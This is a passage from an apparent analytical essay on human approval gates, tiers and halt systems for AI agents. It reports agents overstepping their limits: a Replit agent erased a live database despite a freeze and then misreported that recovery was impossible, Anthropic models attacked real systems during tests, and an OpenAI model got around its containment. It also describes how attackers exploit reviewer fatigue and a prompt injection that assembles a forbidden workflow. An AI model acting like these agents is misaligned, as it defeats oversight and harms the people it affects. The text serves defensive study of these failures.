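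These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described what analysts must do and the source described what one officer did. Public evidence does not show how common the 20-second check was. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the decisive judgement came earlier, when commanders accepted a certain rate of error for a whole class of strikes. The commanders would then have given authority in advance, and the officer checking a name would mostly have been applying their decision.

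An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. Whether it was feasible depends on the pace the army wanted. Fifty analysts working forty-hour weeks could review 30,000 names in about seven and a half weeks if they spent half an hour on each.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

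Automation bias is checking a machine's output too little. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it, as the Vincennes crew did with the correct readings from Aegis.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more, which were partly hidden. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and the respondent could switch to it. The experimenters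 randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when the advice came from an AI, people with a middling background in AI switched most often, 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. These differences are modest.

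Switching to follow advice was often sensible, because the average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than tossing a coin. The curve therefore shows who defers to a machine, but not whether they were wrong to do so.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring error. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people with some university education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%.

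This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training was the cause. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the other group. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the groups took the test three years apart and people weren't randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets also had no commander waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

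An older review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for AI agents, people will become worse at catching an agent's mistakes as the mistakes become rarer.

### What people approve when an agent asks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested three kinds of approval gate on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions that an AI reviewer had not cleared. A third set standing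 rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked every time | AI reviewed first | User set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests each person saw, on average | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

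People who wrote their own rules had the least protection against overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they usually said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. After adjustment, the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked every time. Its difference from the AI-review group was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

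The 67% partly reflects who was asked. Anyone who had chosen "never" for private data got no request to read it, so the people who did get one were probably more permissive to begin with. This selection can't explain the lower total of blocked actions, because that total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setters later, without randomising them. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap between the rule-setters and the group that approved every action was slightly wider, at 25 points.

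These approvals were mostly real judgements. People who were asked every time blocked 60% of the overreaching actions but only about 6% of the necessary ones, so they were telling the two apart. They still approved the other 40% of the overreach, after about eight seconds on each request, even though they had plain descriptions of everyday actions and lost nothing by refusing.

Some of them may simply have liked what the agent proposed. When asked every time, 88% agreed to a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was overreach only because the task did not mention it. Before the simulated day, participants had said what an agent should always, sometimes or never do. In the group that set rules, people approved 24 of the 56 overreaching requests that matched something they had said an agent should never do. Preference is a weaker explanation for those approvals. Participants also reported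 similar control over the agent under all three designs, so their reports are poor evidence of how much control they had.

No real money or files were at stake in Yan's study, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents deleting, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, often by turning on a mode that lets the agent run without asking. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the request gave the user too little information to judge. For example, an agent may ask to run a setup script with one short command, and a user who agrees has authorised whatever code the script contains.

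These reports show that missing information causes losses. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was partly or wholly unrecoverable. The reports cannot show how often approvals fail, because people tend to publish disasters and not uneventful days.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, who repeatedly mentioned a lack of time. One had three hours to deliver some work and said, "I'm not going to read anything". Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in a follow-up survey, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time. This decline in scrutiny as a person handles more requests is called approval fatigue. The share who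 experience it is probably higher than a third, because people rarely overstate their own carelessness.

One interviewee's experience bears on the fourth condition. After the interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent may legitimately look for another route, such as one that avoids a sensitive file, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex had done that or circumvented the refusals. A user who refuses a request needs to specify whether the refusal covers one action or the whole aim behind it.

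Anthropic's usage data suggest that people with more experience of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so fatigue may not fully explain the automatic approvals. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each step (in the loop) to watching the work (on the loop). That may be a good use of attention when an edit is easy to undo, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes a second.

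### When asking more catches less

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose attention runs out. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous request is:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the request's place in the queue and *C* is the number of requests a reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request among the first 25. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous request falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

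Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a day, four of them dangerous, and a filter chooses which ones to send to a person. The expected number of catches is the number of dangerous actions the filter sends, multiplied by the reviewer's average chance of catching one:

| Requests to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
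| 50 | 3 | 87% | 2.6 |
| 300 | 4 | 32% | 1.3 |

The reviewer asked about 5 actions catches more dangerous ones than the reviewer asked about all 300, even though half the dangerous actions never reach the reviewer asked about 5. A reviewer asked about 50 catches more than either. But the comparison depends on how well the filter selects dangerous actions. If only one of the five requests were dangerous, that reviewer would catch one, and asking about all 300 actions would catch slightly more. With these figures, asking about five actions catches more than asking about 300 whenever the filter puts more than 32% of the dangerous actions among the five.

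The number of dangerous actions and the filter's success rate are invented, and the example assumes that dangerous requests arrive evenly through the queue. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes mistakes, that reviewers do not recover with rest, and that every dangerous request is equally easy to spot.

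The model's most important assumption is the 20% floor. If a tired reviewer still caught 60% of dangerous requests, asking about all 300 actions would yield about 2.6 catches, the same as asking about 50. The floor may be too low for obvious dangers, since 77% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. The model probably fits disguised dangers better, because nothing about them prompts the reviewer to look more closely.

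Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, mostly hard cases, which an AI system and some fixed rules had scored for risk. With the reviewer's capacity set at 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions and a filter that forwarded most of them, the attack succeeded 40% of the time in the simulation. With a filter that forwarded about a quarter of them, the attack's success rate stayed at zero until there were roughly 100 harmless actions.

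### Fewer and clearer requests

Cutting the number of requests helps a reviewer who gets too many, but Yan's participants probably didn't. Those who saw 10 requests blocked slightly less overreach than those who saw 18. Turan's model would predict no gain from the cut, because both numbers are below a capacity of 25. The case for sending fewer requests is much stronger for a developer who gets hundreds in a session.

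Removing an approval request also creates a standing permission that nobody reviews, and several permitted steps can together cause harm. Narrow permissions limit this danger. Yan suggests that an agent could learn to message recipients the user has repeatedly approved while still asking about new ones. The user should have to confirm such a rule, though, because repeated approvals may only show that the user was tired.

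Approval prompts can supply the information missing in Zhong and colleagues' reports by stating a command's effects instead of the command itself. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area, shows which files each command altered, and makes the changes permanent only when the user agrees. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed in the staging area for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the file system and needed less from the user.

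This is the most promising of the remedies for file work, because the person decides once the command's effects are known. Before a command runs, even an expert may be unable to predict what it will do. But nobody can undo the leak of a password, so the system still has to ask before an agent reads a sensitive file. A clear description also does not ensure a good decision. Yan's prompts stated the data, recipient or amount involved in plain language, and people still approved 40% of the overreach when asked every time.

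### Planted tests and rotation

A planted test case is a fake request that a reviewer should refuse, mixed in with real ones and set up so that approving it does nothing. It is the most direct way to learn whether approvals are real judgements, because the organisation knows the right answer. Test cases may also keep reviewers alert, since older research found that people check a machine less when it is always right, but none of the studies of agents described here tested this.

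Planted cases are better at exposing bad review than at certifying good review. A reviewer who approves all five planted bad requests is plainly not reading them. But a reviewer who refuses all 20 could still be missing as many as 14% of bad requests, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 planted cases with no errors, and that many tests would tire the reviewer. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, especially if the same few people write them.

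*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating reviewers to protect their attention and training them to notice their own fatigue. Under Turan's formula, twelve people who each handled 25 of the 300 requests would catch all four dangerous actions. In practice, though, each new reviewer would know less about what the agent had been doing, and a request that looks harmless alone may alarm someone who saw the previous ten. It would be better to hand over at the end of a task than after a fixed number of requests.

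Rotation does not maintain standards by itself either, since newcomers can pick up bad habits, as they did in the Talon Anvil strike cell.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a slower decline, the loss of competence. They build on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from AI writing tools, so it is suggestive but not conclusive for agents. But having reviewers do the work themselves for part of each week is easy enough to try anyway, and it keeps up the skill that the third condition requires.

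### An automated first reader

An automated first reader is a second AI system that examines each proposed action and decides whether a person needs to see it. In Yan's study, it referred all seven overreaching actions to the user and cleared eight of the eleven necessary ones, so people had 10 requests to review instead of 18. They still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. A good filter can therefore save people a lot of effort without improving their decisions.

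Those were easy cases. On Turan's harder set, the AI scorer had to stop nearly every safe action to avoid clearing any dangerous one, and a stronger model did only modestly better. Yan tested a model that sorted an agent's tools by what they could do, so that a user's ban on deletion, for example, would cover every tool that could delete. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in a banned category. Newer models will probably improve on these figures. But the right answer is sometimes unclear, which is a deeper problem. When Turan had an AI system play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, the pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one 45. An organisation has to choose how much risk it will accept before a filter can apply that choice.

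The reader's verdict can also distort the human decision. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which found that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. So an interface should show the approver the facts of the action first, and the reader's verdict only after the approver has made a choice. If the two disagree, the approver can look again. This takes a few extra seconds, which is acceptable once the reader has removed most requests.

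Whoever sets up the automated reader gives it release authority in advance for every action it clears. A tired human may still pause at something bizarre, but a reader with a blind spot will pass the same kind of mistake every time. If the reader and the agent run on the same model, they may share the blind spot. People therefore need to check a random sample of what the reader lets through, because its misses will never appear among the requests it sends them.

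## Sorting the actions of AI agents into approval tiers

A filter that decides which of an agent's requests reach a person needs a rule for telling serious actions from trivial ones. How serious an action is and how independently the agent works are separate scales, though people often merge them. Suppose an electricity utility has an AI agent that reads sensors on the network, drafts work orders for repair crews, reschedules maintenance, and can disconnect a feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to a few thousand customers. Reading sensors is nearly harmless, so the agent may do it all night with nobody watching, but a mistake in disconnecting a feeder could kill someone on a home ventilator, even though the agent may do it only when an operator tells it to.

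### What the published schemes sort

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator who directs the work. At the next two levels, the user is a collaborator who shares the work, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice. At the fourth level, the user is an approver who deals only with obstacles and consequential actions. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

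By design, this scale doesn't measure what an agent can do, so an agent whose only tool is a calculator could rank high on it. A lower level also doesn't guarantee lower risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent allowed to earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. They leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to involve the user.

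AWS's guidance for its cloud customers, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions into three tiers by risk and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without human involvement. Medium-risk actions go ahead while the system notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for explicit approval. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Authorization you build*, use five tiers, from reading files to deleting data. Sending an email or publishing a grade needs one person's approval. Irreversible or destructive actions need two people's approval, or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks and a review afterwards.

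Three frameworks from 2026 are written for organisations that deploy agents. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), gives each application one rating for what it can do and another for what it is allowed to do. One of the company's systems helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks, but the company only lets it give advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well.

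*AI-GRACE*, by Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), sets how much independence an agent is allowed for each action, from only presenting information to coordinating broad tasks under supervision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), scores a whole system from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and the number of people it could harm.

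| Scheme | What it sorts | Basis | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Agents | The user's role | The user |
| AWS | Actions | Impact and reversibility | A reviewer, in the top tier only |
| UT Austin | Actions | Consequence and reversibility | One person, or two for irreversible acts |
| Zheng and colleagues | Applications | Capability, then acceptable risk | The organisation, before deployment; a supervisor for some actions |
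| Cuneo and colleagues | Actions within one use | Permitted independence | The organisation, before deployment; a person for each consequential action at the middle level |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole systems | Twelve risk scores | No set approver; the tier determines the safeguards |

Rating a whole system helps decide whether to deploy it, but is too blunt for deciding when the system must ask for approval. Under the rule that Liu and colleagues use, a single score of 3 puts a system in the top tier. They also calculate an average to separate low from medium risk, but it never changes the tier, because a system with no 3s can average 1.5 or more only if it has at least one 2, and one 2 already makes it medium risk. The feeder would put the utility's agent in the top tier, but that rating wouldn't help decide whether the agent should ask before reading a thermometer.

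The two schemes that sort actions by seriousness, from AWS and UT Austin, are closest to military practice. But they mostly determine whether a person must approve an action, and neither requires a more senior person to approve more serious actions. A utility would have to add that requirement itself.

### Five properties that set the tier

The size of the harm refers to the worst harm one action could plausibly cause, including injury, lost money and lost privacy. The number of people affected matters separately, because a small harm to each of 3,000 customers can outweigh a larger harm to one.

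Reversibility is whether someone can restore the earlier state before the harm is done, and with how much effort or expense. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that saves changes to a code repository, where engineers can go back to the previous version, with one that sends control commands to a chemical plant. Someone also has to notice that an action was wrong before they can reverse it. Zheng and colleagues describe the repairs that another of their agents makes to company data as reversible, but warn that a bad repair could degrade the data without anyone noticing.

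Cutting power to a feeder can do permanent harm even though an operator can close the switch again in seconds, because a customer whose ventilator stopped may already be dead. Reclosing the switch can also electrocute a crew that has started work on the line. Reclosing can therefore be more dangerous than the original disconnection and needs its own approval tier.

Speed of spread is how far an action's effects travel before a person can step in. A mistaken work order sits until a planner reads it, but when a feeder goes out, its load may immediately shift to neighbouring lines and overload them.

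The remaining property is uncertainty, meaning how wrong the other four estimates could be. Neither AWS nor Liu and colleagues include it as a separate factor, but it should be one. Otherwise, an action whose effects nobody can forecast will get a tier based on an optimistic guess. In cyber operations, armed forces deal with this by sending the decision to a higher level.

The highest score among the first four properties should set the tier, much as the highest-rated aimpoint sets the rating of a strike, and serious uncertainty should raise the tier by one. Averaging would hide the danger, since an action that scores 3 for harm and 1 on the other four properties averages only 1.4. This rule leads to more approval requests, so the people who set the scores need to reserve the top score for actions that warrant it.

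A dollar limit is much simpler, and companies already use one for employees' spending. It isn't enough on its own because many grave actions cost nothing, such as disconnecting a feeder or emailing a password to a stranger. Like the casualty cut-off, a limit on each action also doesn't cap the total. An agent that may spend $500 at a time and takes 300 actions a day could spend $150,000 a day without asking anyone. A daily budget would cap the total, but it would still restrict a refundable $5,000 order more than the deletion of the only copy of a safety record.

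### Tiers for the utility

All the time limits below are invented, and a real utility would set them with its operators and engineers.

| Action | Who approves | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensors | Nobody; engineers check a sample of the logs | None | Work continues |
| Draft a work order | Nobody for the draft; a planner must issue it | None | The draft waits |
| Move routine maintenance by up to a week | Nobody; the system notifies a planner, who can undo the change | Until the crew sets out | The change stands |
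| Move a safety inspection, or any work on a backup line | Maintenance supervisor | 8 hours, then the duty manager gets 4 | The old date stands |
| Disconnect a feeder for planned work | Control-room operator and shift supervisor | 15 minutes | The feeder stays on |
| Disconnect a feeder in an emergency | Any control-room operator | 30 seconds, then an alarm to everyone on shift | The feeder stays on, with one exception described below |
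| Reconnect a feeder | The agent may not do this | None | An operator does it |

Rescheduling appears twice because the same command can have very different effects. Rescheduling the repainting of a fence is trivial, but postponing the inspection of a cracked insulator may not be. An action's tier therefore has to depend on its target as well as the tool used.

AWS recommends sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, so that the agent doesn't wait forever. UT Austin adds that an operator's absence never counts as permission. That is right for any action that needs approval, but in the notification tier a change stands if nobody responds, which is acceptable because the planner can still undo it.

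A live wire on the ground is the difficult case, because leaving the power on can kill too. Protective relays cut the power automatically after most faults, but a wire lying on dry ground may draw too little current to trip one. A named senior engineer could authorize the agent in advance to disconnect only the affected feeder if sensors and an emergency call both indicated a fallen wire, no operator answered within 30 seconds, and the feeder supplied no hospital or registered ventilator user. The agent would then be acting on the engineer's earlier decision rather than treating the operator's silence as consent.

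### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Approval tiers that classify actions one at a time miss harm that builds up over several actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine because the tool and recipient are permitted and the file name is ordinary, but approving it releases the invoices the user said to hold back.

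They tested four ways to show such a request to a person, each on a different screen. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen, each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
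| Those details, the user's original restriction, and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated gain after adjustment was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. It made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with each of the last two screens. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. Volunteers who know they are in a study and see a bad request every other time are also probably more alert than someone who sees one a month.

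The software behind the screen did better than the people. It keeps a record of where each file came from. When an agent writes a new file *z* after reading the files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file inherits all their origins:

origins(*z*) ⊇ origins(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ origins(*z*ₖ)

A file made from raw invoices therefore keeps that label however many times it is copied. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the label with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In a separate test with two small language models, Hossain and colleagues blocked every action that was not "allowed". Forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other, while each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

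The monitor's memory of earlier steps mattered most. The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on history with this memory, but only 16 without it. It also needs complete records. When some were missing, blocking the unknown cases cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 77%.

At the utility, the agent might ask to postpone a repair to a hospital's backup line in March and to disconnect the main feeder in April. A supervisor could reasonably approve the first request and two other people could reasonably approve the second, but together the approvals would cut off the hospital's power. To prevent this, the software has to work out the state of the network after each proposed action and use it to set the tier. An action that would leave a hospital with no supply belongs in the top tier, even if the command is routine.

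### An instruction is not a gate

In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit, which sells software-building tools, was working on an eleven-day project for the business network SaaStr. UT Austin recounts that on the ninth day, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, the agent ran a command that changed the live database. It erased records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent then told the user that rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked.

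The freeze was only a written instruction, which the model could fail to follow. The agent had one credential that opened both the test database and the live one, and no person saw the exact command before it ran. An approval gate has to be a check in code outside the model that rejects the command unless it has a valid approval. Separate credentials make the gate stronger. The utility should probably write "never disconnect a feeder without permission" in the agent's instructions, but the protection comes from a control system that rejects the command without that permission.

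The agent's false statement about rollback also matters for tiers, because an action's tier depends partly on whether it can be reversed. This agent underestimated what could be recovered, but one that wrongly thinks a deletion is recoverable would put it in too low a tier. People should rate an action as reversible only after they have tested the backup.

### Who may classify an action

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggest that the agent should not set its own tier. In each, a Claude model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

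Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library that most Python programmers install code from. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the model noted early on that uploading it would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. The model then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the date as 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

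The upload was harmless and needed no approval if the target was simulated, but it was an attack if the target was real. The classification depended entirely on this fact, and the agent trying to finish the task was also the one judging whether the target was real.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. After a fuller analysis, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, which it had based on the models' written reasoning. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. In one experiment, other copies of Mythos 5 saw individual outputs from the incident without the history, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy doing the exercise. The same model judged better when it had no task to finish, which is a good reason to have something other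 than the acting agent classify actions.

A separate classifier also should not rely on the agent's reasoning when it assigns a tier. Anthropic found that one set of monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The reasoning may still help the reviewer, and AWS recommends including it in each approval request so that the reviewer can decide quickly.

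Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it, since the company shared a name with the fictional one. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. None of the prompts had specified which systems were in scope, so a clear list would probably have helped.

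In these tests, the usual safeguards were off and people told the models to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Better models may reduce the problem, but 30% is far too high to let an agent decide which of its own actions need permission.

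Anthropic and the firm that built the exercise also wrongly believed it had no internet connection. A sensible rule is to treat every target as real unless a technical check outside the agent shows otherwise. At the utility, the engineers responsible for the network would set the tiers before the agent starts work, and the control software would apply them. The agent could ask for a higher tier than the rules required, but never a lower one. A training simulator would have no connection to the real switches, so confusing the two could do no damage.

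### Exact approvals that expire

An approval should cover one exact action. Approving "the maintenance plan" leaves the agent to choose the feeder and the hour. UT Austin recommends showing the person the precise targets, values and timing, then recording a digital fingerprint of the request. If anyone changes a detail, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gate rejects the command. The approval also records who gave it, works only once, and expires after a set time, which is 15 minutes in UT Austin's example.

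The facts can change while the request stays the same, so the software has to check them again just before acting. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent's order that is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. A program that treats the queued order as already approved would still carry it out. Shajari's design numbers each state of the agent's authority, so an order approved under number 41 fails when the current number is 42, and the agent has to apply again.

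Suppose that at 2:05 p.m. the operator and the supervisor approve disconnecting feeder 12 for 40 minutes, provided the backup line is live. If the backup line fails at 2:10, their approval ends, even though only five minutes have passed and nobody has withdrawn it.

The more exactly an approval specifies an action, the more changes need a new approval, which adds to the approver's load and causes approval fatigue. The approval should therefore cover only the details that affect the tier, such as the feeder, the duration and the state of the backup. Correcting a spelling mistake in the work order shouldn't require a new approval.

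### Standing permissions

Actions in the lower tiers have standing permission, which needs the same kinds of limits. The utility's standing permission for the agent to reschedule routine maintenance would specify the types of job, the longest delay and the maximum number of changes per day, and would expire after perhaps three months unless someone renewed it. The daily limit matters because 200 small changes can together wreck a month's schedule.

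A permission should also lapse when the agent changes. An agent with a new model or tool can behave differently while keeping the same name and password, and Shajari argues that having the same identity isn't enough for it to keep its earlier authority. Liu and colleagues call for a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, tools or setting change.

Organisations will want to widen an agent's permissions as it proves itself, and Zheng and colleagues allow for permissions to be widened or narrowed. However, a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Cuneo and colleagues observe that an absence of incidents is informative only if the organisation would have detected them. Even with perfect detection, by the same arithmetic as for planted tests, 200 rescheduled jobs without an error would be consistent with an error rate of about 1.5%. That rate may be acceptable for repainting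 fences, but it isn't for work on feeders.

### A separate authority to stop

Many more people should be able to stop an agent than to approve its actions, for the same reason that any pilot may break off an attack. At the utility, any operator could halt the agent, but only a supervisor could restart it.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's halt system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the halt system fails. Stopping on failure is a sound default for research, where a needless stop mostly wastes time and money.

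The 35 seconds start only after a person or program decides on a halt. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Acknowledging the alert evidently did not include checking that the model had stopped. With a working 35-second halt, most of the remaining delay would be the time taken to notice the problem.

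An agent can disconnect a feeder in a fraction of a second, too quickly for an operator to halt it, so the action still needs prior approval. Halting the agent halfway through a sequence of switching steps can also do harm. The utility's halt should therefore cancel the agent's credentials at the control system, leave the switches as they are, and give an operator a list of completed and unfinished steps.

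### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. The utility's agent could well qualify because of the feeder. Providers must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

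These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Liu and colleagues criticise the Act for failing to address agents, which were not yet widespread when it appeared. Agents can still fall under it, but the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so it offers little help in sorting the hundreds of actions one agent may take.

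Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is closer to a tier scheme. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance and to define checkpoints that require human approval. It is voluntary and has no compliance date.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, deals with shutting down AI systems rather than approving their actions. It would require powerful AI systems to have a means of shutdown and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain incidents. In early September, the bill was still with a House committee.

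## Does the military case for tiers hold for AI agents?

The case for giving AI agents military-style approval tiers is an argument from analogy, and it has five premises:

1. Tiers have reduced grave errors in military use.
2. They did so by bringing better judgement or more restraint to grave acts.
3. People can recognise an agent's grave acts beforehand.
4. There are enough competent people to approve those acts.
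5. The agent will stop at the gate.

If all five premises are true, agents in high-stakes work should have tiers, unless some other design would do better. Military history can support only premises 1 and 2. The other three depend on facts about agents and the organisations that use them.

### What the military record supports

Premise 1 is harder to establish than the long use of tiers suggests. Civilian deaths mostly moved in the expected direction when approval rules changed, but no published comparison isolates the effect of the approver's rank.

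The argument does not need that comparison. It requires only that some grave acts did not happen because the person who wanted them had to ask someone else. The Talon Anvil strike cell is good evidence of this. Its members used the self-defence label to get around the ordinary approver, which they would have had little reason to do if that approver never stopped anything. Premise 1 is probably true in this weaker form.

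Premise 2 concerns how approval helps. A senior officer's wider view did not help at Mosul or Minab, where the description of the target was wrong. A person approving an agent's action can be misled in the same way, because the description of the action often comes from the agent itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, and wrote reports that concealed failures. Agents also sometimes make up tools or misreport what a real tool returned. In systems where several models plan, act and evaluate in turn, important information can be lost before a person sees any output.

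However, an agent's surroundings are usually much easier to inspect than a house in Mosul. A bank's ledger, for example, shows an account's balance regardless of what the agent reports. Cuneo and colleagues recommend keeping an agent's report of an action separate from the authoritative record of what the system did. An approver with access to that record may be better informed than most strike cells.

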